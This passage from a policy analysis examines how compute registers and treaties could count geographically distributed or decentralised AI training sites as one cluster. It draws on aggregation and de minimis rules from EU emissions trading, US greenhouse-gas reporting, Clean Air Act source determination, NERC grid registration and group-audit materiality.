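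The upload speed and exchange time in the Covenant-72B paper appear inconsistent. The paper gives a maximum upload speed of 110 Mbit/s and an average of 70 seconds per exchange. But with the compression it describes, each update is about 2 GB, which would take well over two minutes to upload at that speed. If the unit should have been megabytes per second, the speed was just under 1 Gbit/s, which is roughly consistent with the reported time. Either speed is far below the 25 Gbit/s in MIRI's treaty draft.

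These are still small projects. Each Covenant-72B participant had to bring at least eight B200 chips, and seventeen such participants have about 310 H100-equivalents, which would fit in one small server room. Under MIRI's draft, each participant would probably have had to register, because eight B200s alone exceed 16 H100-equivalents.

Covenant-72B used about a thousandth of the computation of the largest known training runs, which used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI found that the computation used in decentralised runs had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier models, and calculated that decentralised runs would catch up in five and a half years if both trends held. It doubts that they will catch up, because the organisers would struggle to collect enough hardware. Growth from INTELLECT-1 to Covenant-72B was also slower than the twentyfold trend, with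 computation increasing eightfold in about fifteen months.

How reassuring this is depends on the threshold. Covenant-72B used far less training compute than the 10^26 FLOP in the Commerce proposal, but almost half of the 10^24 FLOP at which MIRI's draft would prohibit training. Sites that each fall below a proposed minimum size could together train a model that exceeds some compute thresholds, at extra cost.

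### Training across company campuses

Large AI companies have also trained across several sites, but they publish less about it. Kryś and colleagues list GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5 as trained in more than one data centre, but OpenAI and Google have not disclosed the distances between the sites. According to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 among several nearby buildings, and Nvidia tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 km apart.

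Google DeepMind (2026) reports using Decoupled DiLoCo to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over much slower links, of 2 to 5 Gbit/s. This seems to be research rather than Google's normal practice. Miller (2026), in *Google Explores Distributed AI Training*, describes it as a possible way to use idle chips around the company's network.

The technical note *multicluster training* compares training across clusters to running one tightly coupled job on three separate US supercomputers. It mentions that Nvidia has proposed updating its communication software to support links between data centres. If that becomes a standard feature, two sites will need less special engineering to work together, and an inspector will learn less from finding the software.

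Epoch AI has calculated how far the conventional method, in which sites exchange data at every step, could go. It imagined a developer that builds data centres totalling 10 GW beside 23 existing gas power plants in the eastern United States and connects them with 4,800 km of fibre to train a model with 72 trillion parameters. Each step takes about five seconds of computing, and the developer wants the exchange to add no more than 5%, or a quarter of a second.

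Signals take about 24 milliseconds to travel 4,800 km of fibre, so distance is only a minor obstacle. Sending the 1.1 million gigabits of gradients takes another 190 milliseconds at 6 million Gbit/s. The exchange therefore fits within the quarter-second available, and a 100-day run would take at most five days longer than at a single site. The network would add less than 1% to the cost of building the data centres.

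Nobody has built such a network. Its links would have 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a major transatlantic cable. Nvidia's test is the only published evidence cited here for conventional training over a comparable distance, and it used two sites rather than 23. Epoch AI itself expects companies to prefer single campuses where they can get the power, and to spread training over several sites mainly above 10 GW.

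The imaginary network would be an easy case for a compute register. Its links are 20,000 times as fast as the 300 Gbit/s in the Commerce proposal, and even its smallest site has about 300 MW, so almost any rule would require each site to be declared on its own. Link speed identifies this kind of cluster very well but does much worse with small sites, where the regulator needs an aggregation rule more.

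### Why inference and reinforcement learning need less

Sites used only for inference (running a finished model) can work separately because their regular traffic is text. A page of text takes up a few kilobytes. The parameters of a 72-billion-parameter model take up 144 GB, but a site has to receive them only when there is a new version.

Scher and Thiergart suggest using this difference by physically limiting the data that can enter or leave a group of perhaps 128 chips to a level that is enough for text but not for gradients. The limit would restrict what the sites can do, so an inspector wouldn't have to guess what they are doing. But methods like those in Covenant-72B have made updates much smaller, so the limit would now have to be lower than the size of ordinary gradients suggests.

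Reinforcement learning, which developers use to improve a model after its main training (pretraining), falls in between. The model makes many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make the better attempts more likely. Making the attempts is inference and can happen at scattered sites, which send back text and occasionally receive new parameters. In the asynchronous form, the sites don't have to wait for the newest version of the model, and according to Epoch AI, attempts often come from a version two to five steps old.

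The start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model, in this way with more than 800 machines. The machines making attempts used four times as much computing power as those adjusting the parameters, so a regulator that recognised only the traffic of pretraining could miss four-fifths of the computing power. The run is good evidence that scattered machines can share this work. It is weaker evidence that the work was worth doing, because Kryś and colleagues mention tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than the model it started from, although it is unclear whether decentralisation was to blame.

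This matters most for a treaty like MIRI's, which limits post-training as well as pretraining. A drafter should state whether the computation used to make attempts counts towards a model threshold. If it does, the sites that make those attempts belong in the cluster, no matter how slow their links are.

### Capability and use

A rule can count sites as one cluster if they are able to work together, or only if they actually do. The first test covers far too much, because almost any two data centres with an internet connection could now share some kind of training run. But actual use changes from day to day, and a company that uses two campuses separately to serve customers this week could start a joint training run next week.

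A reasonable standard between them is that two sites belong together if their operators have set up the connection and software to run one task across both, whether or not they are running one now. An inspector can't determine this from a map or a network diagram, so drafters use simpler criteria. Four of these are a shared building or campus, link speed, transitive connection and actual joint work, and each misclassifies some sites.

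### Same building or campus

Location is the easiest criterion to check, and when Executive Order 14110 set its interim conditions in 2023, large models were still normally trained on a cluster in one data centre. But this criterion wrongly treats the two data centres in Nvidia's test as separate clusters, even though they trained one model together from 1,000 km apart. It would also mistakenly count the unconnected machines of two unrelated companies as one cluster if the companies rented neighbouring buildings on the same campus.

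Wrongly counting neighbouring sites as one cluster is easier to correct than missing a link between distant sites. The regulator can treat sites on one campus as a single cluster unless the operators show that their networks are separate. No similar correction exists for distant sites, because an operator has no reason to volunteer a link that the rule doesn't ask about.

### Link speed

A test based on connection speed would wrongly separate two of the regions in Google DeepMind's experiment. They were connected at 2 to 5 Gbit/s, well below both the 300 Gbit/s in the Commerce proposal and MIRI's 25 Gbit/s. MIRI's draft would still join them because it also covers sites that perform a workload together. A speed test would also wrongly join two cloud data centres with a 400 Gbit/s line that carries only backup copies of customers' files.

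Lowering the limit does not solve this. Google DeepMind describes 2 to 5 Gbit/s as fairly easy to get from existing internet connections between data centres, so a limit of 2 Gbit/s would count a huge number of unrelated sites as parts of the same cluster. The contributors to Pluralis-8B had slower connections, with a median download speed of 703 Mbit/s and a minimum of about 200 Mbit/s, speeds that plenty of offices and homes have.

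A fast link between two AI sites is still worth asking about, because dedicated fibre is expensive and an operator with thousands of chips at each end should be able to explain what the link is for. But a slow link is no longer a good reason to assume that two sites are separate. The 25 and 300 Gbit/s limits would therefore work better for deciding when to ask about a link than for deciding which sites form one cluster.

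### Transitive connection

A transitive test, which counts sites as one cluster if a chain of links connects them, suits a company that connects its campuses in a ring. In Epoch AI's hypothetical ring network, most pairs of sites communicate through other sites.

The test has to limit how far a chain of fast links can extend, though. Suppose a bank and a university each lease a 400 Gbit/s line to the same cloud company. The two have never exchanged data, but because both are linked to the cloud company, a test without a limit would wrongly count them, the company and its other large customers as one cluster.

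The test can also separate sites that trained the same model. Participants in Covenant-72B had no direct links to each other for training. Each uploaded its updates to a commercial storage service, and the others downloaded them from there. If the rule counts only direct links between AI machines, it treats any two participants as separate clusters. If it also counts connections through the storage service, and sets the minimum speed low enough, it joins the participants to each other and to every other customer of the service.

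The rule would work better if it followed a chain through a third party's equipment only when the sites at both ends use it for the same task. It would then treat the bank and the university as separate and the two participants as one cluster, but applying it would require evidence of joint work as well as of the network connection.

### Actual joint work

This criterion gets closest to what the regulator wants to know, and it works at any distance and any link speed. It also covers reinforcement learning if the rule is written to include it. However, it wrongly counts two campuses as separate when a company has connected and equipped them for joint training but currently uses them for separate customers. A link-speed test would probably count them together, and a common-control test might too, because control doesn't change when an operator switches tasks.

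The opposite error can occur when two universities each own a thousand AI chips and each lend one graphics card to a volunteer run. Because their sites have worked together, a rule that adds whole sites would treat all 2,000 chips as one cluster. Adding only the chips that took part avoids this. The rule should also exclude sites that merely run copies of the same finished model, since otherwise the data centres running any large chatbot would count as one cluster.

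The bigger difficulty is proving that sites worked together, though open runs usually leave records. In Pluralis-8B, a single program admitted every machine and assigned its work, and the company kept a score for each contributor. Covenant-72B used a public blockchain, from which Lidin and colleagues counted at least 70 participants. They could not give an exact number because an account can change owners. Accounts also don't include a physical location, so a regulator would need the organiser's help to connect one to a site.

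When one company runs all the sites, the evidence is in its own job schedules and software settings, and the regulator has to demand these records or rely on a declaration. Outside measurements are less certain. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cites classifiers that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy from power use, network traffic and similar signals. However, they were used in cooperative cloud environments, and accuracy falls when training is spread over several providers. Kryś and colleagues think investigators might detect joint work from how much data a site exchanges and with which addresses, but only if cloud companies share information. INTELLECT-1's machines exchanged updates only every 38 minutes, so there may be little traffic to observe.

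A drafter could therefore require operators to report any task they run across sites, and use the other criteria to decide whom to ask. A regulator that found a fast link or a shared campus would presume the sites were a cluster until the operators explained the connection, without having to prove that a particular run had taken place.

Rules also need to specify when machines are counted. The Pluralis-8B run lasted 40 days, and contributors' machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. A register that operators update every 90 days, as in MIRI's draft, could miss the whole run, and a count on any single day would show only about 60 of the 330 contributed machines. The organiser of a joint run should report every machine that took part and the total computation, because a regulator can compare that total with a model threshold.

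## Adding separate sites together: methods from emissions and electricity rules

It is hard to prove that two sites work together, so a drafter will want grounds for adding sites together that an official can check more easily. Regulators of emissions and electricity have dealt with a similar problem for decades with boilers, oil wells and wind turbines, which are often too small to matter alone but together can burn as much fuel or supply as much power as a large plant. Rules in Europe and North America add them up on different grounds, and each would treat scattered AI chips differently.

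### Boilers at one installation

The EU Emissions Trading System requires factories and power stations to give up an allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. It is meant to cover large users of fuel, whether they burn it in one large boiler or six medium ones. If the size threshold applied to each boiler separately, a factory could stay outside the system by buying smaller boilers.

The EU directive, as amended in 2023, requires operators to add up the rated thermal input of all the fuel-burning units at an installation, except those under 3 MW. Rated thermal input is the heat content of the fuel a unit can burn each second. The system covers the installation if the total exceeds 20 MW.

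Suppose a paper mill has a 12 MW boiler, a 6 MW boiler and four heaters of 2.5 MW each. Together they come to 28 MW, but the heaters don't count towards the test, so the total is 18 MW and the mill is exempt. If the mill buys a 3 MW dryer, the total rises to 21 MW and the system covers the mill. Under another point of the same annex, the mill's emissions permit must then include every unit that burns fuel, apart from certain waste incinerators. The permit therefore includes the four heaters and covers 31 MW.

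The two steps treat small units differently because they have different purposes. The test only has to identify installations large enough to regulate, and it would be tedious for thousands of small firms to list every heater just to find out that they are exempt. Once the system covers a mill, the mill pays for each tonne it emits, so its figures have to be complete. If the permit also left out small units, the mill could save money by burning more of its fuel in them. Including the heaters adds little work, because a mill that monitors its large boilers already has the staff and fuel records to do it.

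The 3 MW floor leaves a gap. Seven boilers of 2.9 MW have a combined input of 20.3 MW, but they count as zero in the test, as would seventy of them. Few factories are likely to exploit this because a row of small boilers is an awkward way to make steam. But AI chips are already small, and their owner loses much less by keeping them in small groups.

A compute rule with the same structure could add up all machines at a site that have at least 1 H100-equivalent each, and require a declaration if they total more than 16 H100-equivalents. The declaration would list every AI chip and high-end graphics card at the site. For example, a laboratory might have two eight-chip H100 servers and 30 gaming computers, which have about a third of an H100-equivalent each by Baker and colleagues' figures. The gaming computers are too small to count towards the threshold, so the total is 16 and the laboratory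 is exempt. If it buys a workstation with one H100, the total rises to 17 and it has to declare about 27 H100-equivalents, because the declaration includes the gaming computers.

A drafter could also apply the two steps to a whole company, but the floor would have to be low. If the test ignored sites below 16 H100-equivalents, the company with 12 at each of a thousand sites would again have a total of zero. The EU's floor is 15% of its limit. A floor at 15% of 16 would be 2.4 H100-equivalents, which would include all the company's sites but exclude an office with two H100s.

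The directive adds units together only within one installation, so a supermarket chain with a 1 MW boiler in each of 500 shops is exempt. The EU covers small sources like these through a separate trading system for buildings, road transport and smaller industry. Companies that release fuel for consumption report the quantity and multiply it by an emission factor to calculate emissions. Similarly, chip sellers could report their sales, which could cover small owners of AI chips without adding any sites together. But unlike fuel, which is burned only once, chips can be resold or moved to another country, so the sales record would become less accurate over time.

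For aircraft, which have no fixed site, the EU adds up emissions by operator. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Directive* (2026) would exempt an aircraft operator's flights if together they emit less than 1,000 tonnes a year. The proposal would keep the 20 MW limit for installations and the 3 MW floor. It is not yet law, because the European Parliament and the Council still have to negotiate it (HSF Kramer, *EU ETS review*, 2026).

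The current version of the test has applied since 1 January 2026. Before that, operators also left out units that burned only biomass, such as wood. They now have to count these units, but the directive exempts a whole installation if qualifying biomass accounts for more than 95% of its average emissions over five years.

### Oil wells in one basin

The US Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program has a test based on emissions rather than equipment. J. J. Keller's *EPA extends 2025 GHG reporting deadline* (2026) gives the general threshold for large industrial sources as 25,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year, a unit that converts other greenhouse gases into the amount of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect. For most industries, a "facility" is a group of sources in one place with the same owner or operator. That definition does not suit oil producers, who may run hundreds of well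 pads many miles apart. (A well pad is the cleared ground around one or more wells.)

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked for comments on whether to define a facility as a well pad, an oil field or a geological basin. The choice can determine whether a company has to report. Suppose a producer has 200 well pads in one basin, with 40 in each of five fields, and each pad emits 300 tonnes a year. Each field then emits 12,000 tonnes, which is still below the 25,000-tonne reporting threshold. The basin emits 60,000 tonnes, so the producer has to report only if the basin is the facility.

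EPA's rule in the Code of Federal Regulations counts all of a producer's oil and gas production equipment in a single basin as one facility if it is under common ownership or common control, including "leased, rented, or contracted activities". A producer therefore can't leave out a compressor by renting it. A compute rule should have similar wording to cover chips that an operator rents in another company's building.

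EPA's help desk says the agency wanted a definition that every producer could apply directly and that would be practical and cost-effective. Using basins probably helped because their boundaries already existed. The federal regulations in the eCFR refer to a 1991 map of geological provinces by the American Association of Petroleum Geologists. A producer can look up which basin a well is in but cannot easily get the boundary moved. For local gas networks, EPA instead uses the distribution company as regulated by one state's utility commission.

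But any boundary can split an operator's total into parts that each fall below the reporting threshold. For example, a producer that emits 24,000 tonnes in each of three basins reports none of its 72,000 tonnes.

Under a similar rule for compute, an operator would add up the compute at all its sites in a region and declare them if the total exceeded a limit. If the company with a thousand sites spread them evenly over the 50 US states, it would have 240 H100-equivalents in each. With a limit of 1,000 per state it would declare nothing, but with the same limit for the whole country it would have to declare all 12,000.

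A company can put a rack of chips on whichever side of a boundary suits it, whereas an oil well has to be above its oil. AI also has no natural equivalent of an oil basin, since distance is only a minor obstacle for sites with fast enough links. A compute rule should therefore define its region as the largest area over which the regulator has authority. Subtotals for smaller regions are still useful for grid planning, but the regulator can calculate them from the operator's full declaration.

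The reporting programme may not last. EPA's *Reconsideration of the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program* (2025), published in September, proposes to end reporting for most kinds of source. Local gas distribution would leave the programme permanently, and the other nine segments of the oil and gas industry would not report again until reporting year 2034, according to EPA's *Reconsideration of GHGRP Proposal Fact Sheet* (2025).

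The agency had not finalised this proposal by late October 2026, according to National Law Review's *States Continue to Expand GHG Reporting as EPA Delays Federal Requirements Again*. The basin definition therefore remains in force. The agency has twice postponed the deadline for reports on 2025 emissions, from 31 March to 30 October 2026 and then to 10 March 2027, three weeks before the reports on 2026 emissions are due on 31 March. Two environmental groups have sued over the second delay, which the agency ordered without first asking for comments. National Law Review sensibly recommends that the more than 8,000 facilities in the programme keep collecting data. A drafter who copies the definition should add that the programme's future is uncertain.

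### Well sites a quarter of a mile apart

Air-quality permits in the United States also depend on which pieces of equipment count as one source. Under the Clean Air Act, a "major source" needs an operating permit and may need a stricter construction permit. The operating-permit threshold is 100 tons a year for most pollutants, and lower in some heavily polluted areas. According to National Law Review's *EPA Promulgates Final Rule*, several activities are treated as one source if they belong to the same industrial grouping, are under common control, and are on "contiguous or adjacent properties".

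For years the meaning of "adjacent" was unclear. In a 2007 memorandum, the EPA told officials to focus on physical distance in oil and gas cases. It withdrew the memorandum in 2009 and went back to deciding each case on its facts, which could include whether two sites depended on each other.

The dispute reached a federal appeals court in a case about Summit Petroleum's gas treatment plant in Michigan. Summit's pipelines brought gas to the plant from about 100 wells, which were between 500 feet and eight miles away and spread over about 43 square miles. The plant emitted just under 100 tons a year, so adding even one well's emissions could make it a major source. EPA concluded that the plant and the wells were adjacent because they worked together. Summit argued that the plain meaning of "adjacent" concerns physical distance, and in 2012 the court agreed.

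EPA then tried to confine the ruling to the four states under that court. A second appeals court rejected this in 2014 because the agency's own regulations required it to treat regions consistently. Bricker Graydon's *EPA issues a final rule regarding “Source Determination for Certain Emission Units”* describes EPA's 2016 rule as a response to the Summit case.

The proposal, EPA's *Source Determination for Certain Emission Units* (2015), offered two definitions. One relied on distance. Under the other, according to Pillsbury's *EPA Charts Middle Path*, officials would have decided case by case whether equipment on separate sites was functionally interrelated. The final rule combines distance with a narrower test for equipment. Oil and gas sites are adjacent if they are on the same surface site, or if they are within a quarter of a mile of one another "and they share equipment", according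 to the wording quoted in Winston & Strawn's *EPA Finalizes Source Determination Rule for Oil and Gas Sector* (2016). Shared equipment can be a storage tank, a device that separates oil from gas, or an emission control. The rule took effect on 2 August 2016, according to Jones Day's *Evolution of Source Determination for Certain Emission Units* (2016).

Suppose a company has two well sites 1,200 feet apart, which is within the quarter-mile (1,320-foot) limit. One emits 60 tons a year, the other emits 45, and both use the same storage tank. They count as one source emitting 105 tons a year and need the permit. If each site had its own tank and they shared nothing else, they would count as two sources, and neither would be major. The same would be true if they shared a tank but were 1,400 feet apart.

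The way the agency measures the distance also limits how far a chain of sites can extend. For construction permits, Pillsbury notes, the quarter of a mile runs from the centre of the equipment at the new or modified source. If three sites lie in a line, each 1,200 feet from the next and sharing a tank with it, a new site in the middle is within range of both others, while a new site at the end is within range of only the middle one. The group therefore depends on which site the company built last. This is a little arbitrary, but it prevents a fifty-mile chain of wells from counting as one source.

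This test would be useful for defining a site in a compute register. Executive Order 14110 left open whether two buildings on a campus were one data centre or two. A drafter could count buildings under common control as one site if they are within 400 metres of each other and share a substation, a cooling plant or a network room. Two halls with 6,000 H100-equivalents each, 350 metres apart and served by one substation, would count as one site of 12,000, above a minimum of 10,000. At 450 metres they would be two sites, both exempt. An operator could choose the longer distance to stay exempt, so the test should not be the only way to add sites together.

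A compute rule should not require sites to be in the same industrial grouping before counting them together. A carmaker might own one cluster for training driving software while a subsidiary rents out another next door. Official classifications could put the two businesses in different industries, even though the chips are interchangeable.

EPA's decision not to judge functional interrelatedness would do more harm in a compute rule than it does in emissions rules. When officials treat a distant well as a separate source, the well may escape stricter controls, but an inspector can still measure its emissions. Two distant halls that train one model are dangerous or interesting mainly because they are functionally interrelated, and a rule that ignores this would miss them. But a regulator that has to decide whether each pair of sites is interrelated can expect a lot of trouble, as the history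 of "adjacent" shows.

### Generators at a common connection

Grid rules deal more directly with whether separate equipment acts together. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes reliability standards for the high-voltage grid. It needs to identify generators whose failure could disturb the grid, without making the owner of every small turbine follow its standards.

NERC's definition of the bulk electric system includes a generator that connects at 100 kilovolts (kV) or more if its rating exceeds 20 megavolt-amperes (MVA). One MVA is roughly 1 MW for this purpose. The definition also includes smaller generators if the ratings at their plant add up to more than 75 MVA. A plant with four 18 MVA generators (72 MVA in total) is therefore outside the definition, and a plant with five (90 MVA) is inside. A single 21 MVA generator is also inside, although the four-generator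 plant is more than three times as large. The higher limit for groups makes sense if four machines seldom fail at once.

NERC has a separate clause for wind and solar farms because they consist of many small units. It counts the units together if they exceed 75 MVA in total and connect through a system "designed primarily for delivering such capacity" to a common point at 100 kV or more. Thirty 3 MVA turbines connected this way would count together, but thousands of rooftop solar panels would not, because the local wires that connect them exist mainly to supply customers.

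Several incidents in California and Texas then showed that small solar units can fail together. Solar farms, batteries and most new wind turbines connect through inverters, electronic devices that convert their output to the grid's alternating current. Inverters with similar settings respond to a disturbance in similar ways, and in these incidents a fault on a power line caused many of them to cut their output at once. In November 2022 FERC, the federal regulator, ordered NERC to register more inverter-based plants. The criteria FERC approved in 2024 apply to those with a total of at least 20 MVA that connect at 60 kV or more, and NERC planned to register them by May 2026. The new criteria include a solar farm with ten 4 MVA inverters on a 69 kV line, which was too small and connected at too low a voltage to meet the old definition.

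For these plants, the limit for a group is now the same as for a single large generator, which suits equipment that tends to fail all at once. Data centres can behave like this too. In July 2024, a power line fault in northern Virginia led data centres with a combined load of about 1,500 MW to switch to their backup supplies almost simultaneously, which left the grid with far more power than it needed.

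NERC set up a task force on large loads that year and sent utilities an alert with recommendations in September 2025. Its registry then had categories for generators, utilities and grid operators but none for electricity customers, so even a 500 MW data centre did not have to register because of its demand. NERC was considering whether to register such loads directly, so its current registry criteria are worth checking for anyone who runs a large data centre. Two other 20 MW figures are easy to confuse with a registration limit, but neither puts a data centre on NERC's registry. The US Energy Secretary used 20 MW in October 2025 when he asked FERC for rules on connecting large loads to the transmission grid, and BAAJA uses it to allocate costs.

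A compute rule on the same pattern could require operators to declare any site above 16 H100-equivalents, and to declare smaller sites if they are connected by a network designed primarily to run tasks across them and together exceed a higher total. Keeping the ratio of 20 to 75 would set that total at 60. A company with five connected sites of 12 H100-equivalents each would be exactly at the limit and exempt, but a sixth site of the same size would bring the total to 72 and make all six reportable.

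The word "primarily" would solve one of the problems with chains of fast links. The bank and the university with lines to the same cloud company would stay separate, because nobody designed those lines to run a task across both institutions. But the participants in Covenant-72B trained their model through a commercial storage service and ordinary internet connections. Neither existed primarily for the run, so the rule would miss all the participants.

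### What each ground adds and misses

The boiler, oil, air-permit and grid rules use five grounds between them for adding equipment together, often in combination. A compute regulator who used only one of them would make these errors:

| Ground for adding sites | Evidence | Sites it would add needlessly | Sites it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proximity | Map | Rival firms' data centres on neighbouring plots | One company's clusters in two cities |
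| Shared equipment | Building and electrical plans | Unrelated tenants with one cooling plant | Distant sites that share only a network |
| Common connection | Network plans and contracts | Campuses whose private fibre carries only backups | Volunteers who train over the public internet |
| Common control | Company records and leases | Branch offices that never work together | Unrelated owners who train a model together |
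| Region | Addresses | Every unconnected site in the area | Parts of a cluster outside the area |

Proximity and region are the easiest criteria to check, but neither is much use for estimating AI capacity. Both oil and gas rules that use these criteria also require common control, so that there is one company to hold responsible.

Common control is the best basis for adding distant sites together in a general register. The operator already knows which sites it runs, and it cannot escape the test by slowing the link between them or moving a building another hundred metres away. The test will needlessly add together some sites that have only their operator in common, but this does little harm if the form is short. A retailer might have to list a dozen chips in each of its warehouses, and an official could then ignore them. The test would be harder to justify if crossing the limit also required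 an inspection of every warehouse.

A treaty that restricts training has to add sites together if they share a connection or work jointly, because two states or two companies could combine their chips without either controlling the other. It should also add together sites under common control, even if they are not connected, because a company could otherwise keep its sites disconnected until after the count.

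### Tonnes and chips

Carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate wherever it is emitted. If three oil wells emit 300 tonnes each, the total is 900 tonnes whether the wells are in one county or on three continents, even if nothing connects them. (Sulphur dioxide mostly harms people nearby, so air-permit rules have a better reason to consider distance.) The limits on which wells to add together mainly determine who has to report and which rules apply to them.

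Chips at separate sites do not add up so simply. For training, one could write

useful speed = k × (speed at site 1 + speed at site 2 + …)

where k is 1 if the sites work together as well as a single site would, and close to 0 if they can hardly share the task at all. Its value depends on the links, the size of the model and the training method. For eight sites, Epoch AI's figures put k at about 0.67. For running copies of a finished model at each site, k is close to 1.

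Multiplying an operator's total by k before comparing it with a limit, which might seem fairer, would change less than one might expect. Epoch AI extrapolated a sixfold loss of efficiency for 10,000 sites. If the company's thousand sites of 12 H100-equivalents each did that badly, its 12,000 H100-equivalents would be as useful as 2,000 at one site. At 40% utilisation, they would still need only about two weeks to train a model as good as one that takes 10^24 FLOP at a single site. Sites would also lose time waiting for data, but k would have to fall to about 0.0013 before the company's useful speed was no greater than that of the 16 H100s that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored.

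A legal discount would also go out of date whenever someone published a better way to train over slow links, and it would reward operators for splitting up their hardware, which an aggregation rule is supposed to prevent. The register should therefore add up the chips' full rated speeds. An analyst who wants to know how quickly the chips could train a model can apply a discount afterwards and revise it as methods improve.

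Emissions from a thousand independent factories combine in the air without anyone planning it, so an inventory that leaves them out understates the harm. Chips held by a thousand unrelated owners, with 12 H100-equivalents each, do not combine until someone organises a joint run. A treaty inspector therefore loses little by counting the owners separately until then, provided the organiser has to report the run and the rule adds together only the chips that take part. An official who wants to know the country's total capacity still needs an estimate of what the thousand owners have, and chip sales are a better source for that than any aggregation rule.

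The 25,000-tonne test uses a full year of emissions, so a producer can't reduce its total by rearranging its wells in December. A chip count taken on a single day is easier to reduce, because an operator can lend, sell or switch off chips shortly beforehand. A register should therefore use the highest total during the reporting period. If a company had 12,000 H100-equivalents in May and moved 11,990 of them to a subsidiary or a foreign site in June, its return for the second quarter should still show 12,000.

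The grounds are most useful when applied in a fixed order. A drafter could use proximity and shared equipment to decide which buildings make up a site, then use common control to add up all of one operator's sites in the country. The drafter could then add chips across different operators if the chips are used for the same task or are on a network built for joint tasks. Once a total exceeded the limit, the declaration would include the small machines left out of the test, as the mill's permit includes its heaters. With a national limit of 1,000 H100-equivalents, the company with a thousand sites would have to declare even if it had cut every link between them. A thousand unrelated owners would have to declare only if more than 1,000 H100-equivalents of their chips were used in the same run.

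## Leaving small sites out: materiality and capped exemptions

An operator that has to add up the compute at all its sites may want to leave out the chips in its offices, laboratories and shops, which are often a tiny part of the total. A drafter can reasonably allow this if the exemption has a cap.

### Why a limit per site is not enough

If a rule ignores every site smaller than some limit L, an operator with n such sites can omit a total of almost n × L. Because the operator chooses n, the rule doesn't cap this total, which is why the company with a thousand sites could leave out all its chips.

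A percentage limit on each site fails in the same way. Suppose an operator may ignore any site that holds less than 1% of its total. Each of the company's sites holds 0.1%, so the company declares nothing. If it divided the hardware among two thousand sites, each site's share would be even smaller.

A capped exemption tests the sum of the exempt sites instead:

q1 + q2 + … + qn ≤ C

Each q is the computing speed at one exempt site, and C is the cap. Splitting a site in two leaves the sum unchanged, so the operator gains nothing.

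The size of C depends on materiality, the most omission or error a total can contain and still be reliable for its purpose. An industrial survey of the invented country could leave out 12,000 H100-equivalents out of a million, while a treaty inspector who wants to rule out a year-long secret run of 10^24 FLOP can leave out only about 80.

### Error limits in a group audit

Auditors use materiality because they cannot check every invoice. They accept small errors in a company's accounts if the errors together would not change what an investor or lender decides. Judging the combined effect is harder in a group of companies, where different auditors may check different subsidiaries and each sees only part of the total.

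The international standard for group audits is the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board's *International Standard on Auditing 600 (Revised)* (2022). It defines aggregation risk as the probability that uncorrected and undetected errors together exceed materiality for the group's accounts. To reduce this risk, the group auditor must set a lower error limit for each separately tested part of the group than for the group as a whole. These limits should ordinarily be lower when there are more parts.

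Suppose errors of €10 million would be material for a group with nine subsidiaries. The group auditor leaves a margin and uses a limit of €7 million. If each subsidiary's auditor used the same limit, each could miss an error of just under €7 million, and the group's accounts could be wrong by almost €63 million. The group auditor might therefore set a limit of €2 million for each subsidiary.

Nine limits of €2 million add up to €18 million, which is still more than the group's limit. The IAASB allows this and treats the choice of limits as a matter of judgement, not a mechanical calculation. This can be safe because the errors partly cancel out if they are independent and equally likely to be too high or too low. Under those assumptions, nine errors of €2 million typically leave a net error of about √9 × €2 million, or €6 million. They add up to €18 million only if they are all too high or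 all too low.

A low error limit affects how closely someone looks at each subsidiary's figures, but it doesn't exempt any subsidiary. The company still has to include every subsidiary in its accounts, and the group auditor has to check that it has. When a group is made up of many parts that are immaterial individually but material together, the IAASB suggests testing their records centrally where possible, or testing a selection of the parts. A compute regulator could likewise check purchase records and a sample of sites, after the operator had declared all its sites.

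Audit materiality would be a bad basis for letting operators leave sites out, because omissions all lower the total and so do not cancel. If a clerk miscounts by 12 H100-equivalents at each of a thousand sites, sometimes too high and sometimes too low, the total will typically be off by about 380. If the operator omits 12 at each site, the total will be 12,000 too low.

Auditors look for fraud, and the IAASB has them consider which parts of a group are most susceptible to it. But they base the limit for each part partly on the errors they expect and those found in earlier audits. An operator hiding chips has no reason to follow the pattern of past errors. It would also know the cap, because the rule is published, and could use the full exemption for the chips it most wanted to hide.

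### Small fuel streams in emissions monitoring

Once the EU's emissions trading system covers a factory, the factory has to monitor all its fuels, even those burned in boilers under 3 MW. A separate rule reduces the work for the small ones.

That rule is in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/2066* (2018), which divides an installation's emissions into "source streams", such as natural gas or diesel. The operator may select some streams as de minimis, meaning too small to justify full measurement. Together they must account for less than this amount of fossil carbon dioxide a year:

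cap = the greater of 1,000 tonnes and 2% of the installation's emissions, but never more than 20,000 tonnes

A small paper mill might emit 12,000 tonnes a year: 10,900 from natural gas, 500 from diesel, 400 from heating oil and 200 from propane. Two per cent of the total is 240 tonnes, so the 1,000-tonne figure applies. The three minor fuels total 1,100 tonnes, which is over that limit, but the mill can select any two of them.

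A refinery that emits 400,000 tonnes must keep its de minimis streams below a combined 8,000 tonnes, or 2% of its emissions. A steelworks that emits 3 million tonnes would be allowed 60,000 at 2%, but the ceiling reduces this to 20,000, or 0.67% of its emissions. The fixed minimum applies to sites that emit up to 50,000 tonnes in total, and the ceiling applies to those that emit more than a million.

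Even a de minimis stream counts toward the total. The operator may estimate it instead of meeting the usual standards for meters and laboratory tests, but it must cover every source and estimate conservatively. The regulation defines this as using assumptions that prevent emissions from being understated. If the mill's records suggest that its diesel emitted between 450 and 500 tonnes, it should report 500 and give up 500 allowances.

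The European Commission also requires that figures be "neither systematically nor knowingly inaccurate". An operator that deliberately left out the 200 tonnes from propane would break this requirement, even though 200 is less than 1,000. A compute rule should have the same provision, so that operators can use the cap only for the omissions it describes.

For larger streams, the operator can decline to improve measurement if it would cost too much. The regulation values each tonne of improved accuracy at €80. Suppose a new meter would reduce the uncertainty of the mill's gas figure from 7.5% to 5%. The improvement is 2.5% of 10,900 tonnes, or about 273 tonnes, so the operator can decline the meter if it costs more than €21,800 a year. An H100-equivalent missing from a register has no market price, so a drafter copying this test would have to invent one.

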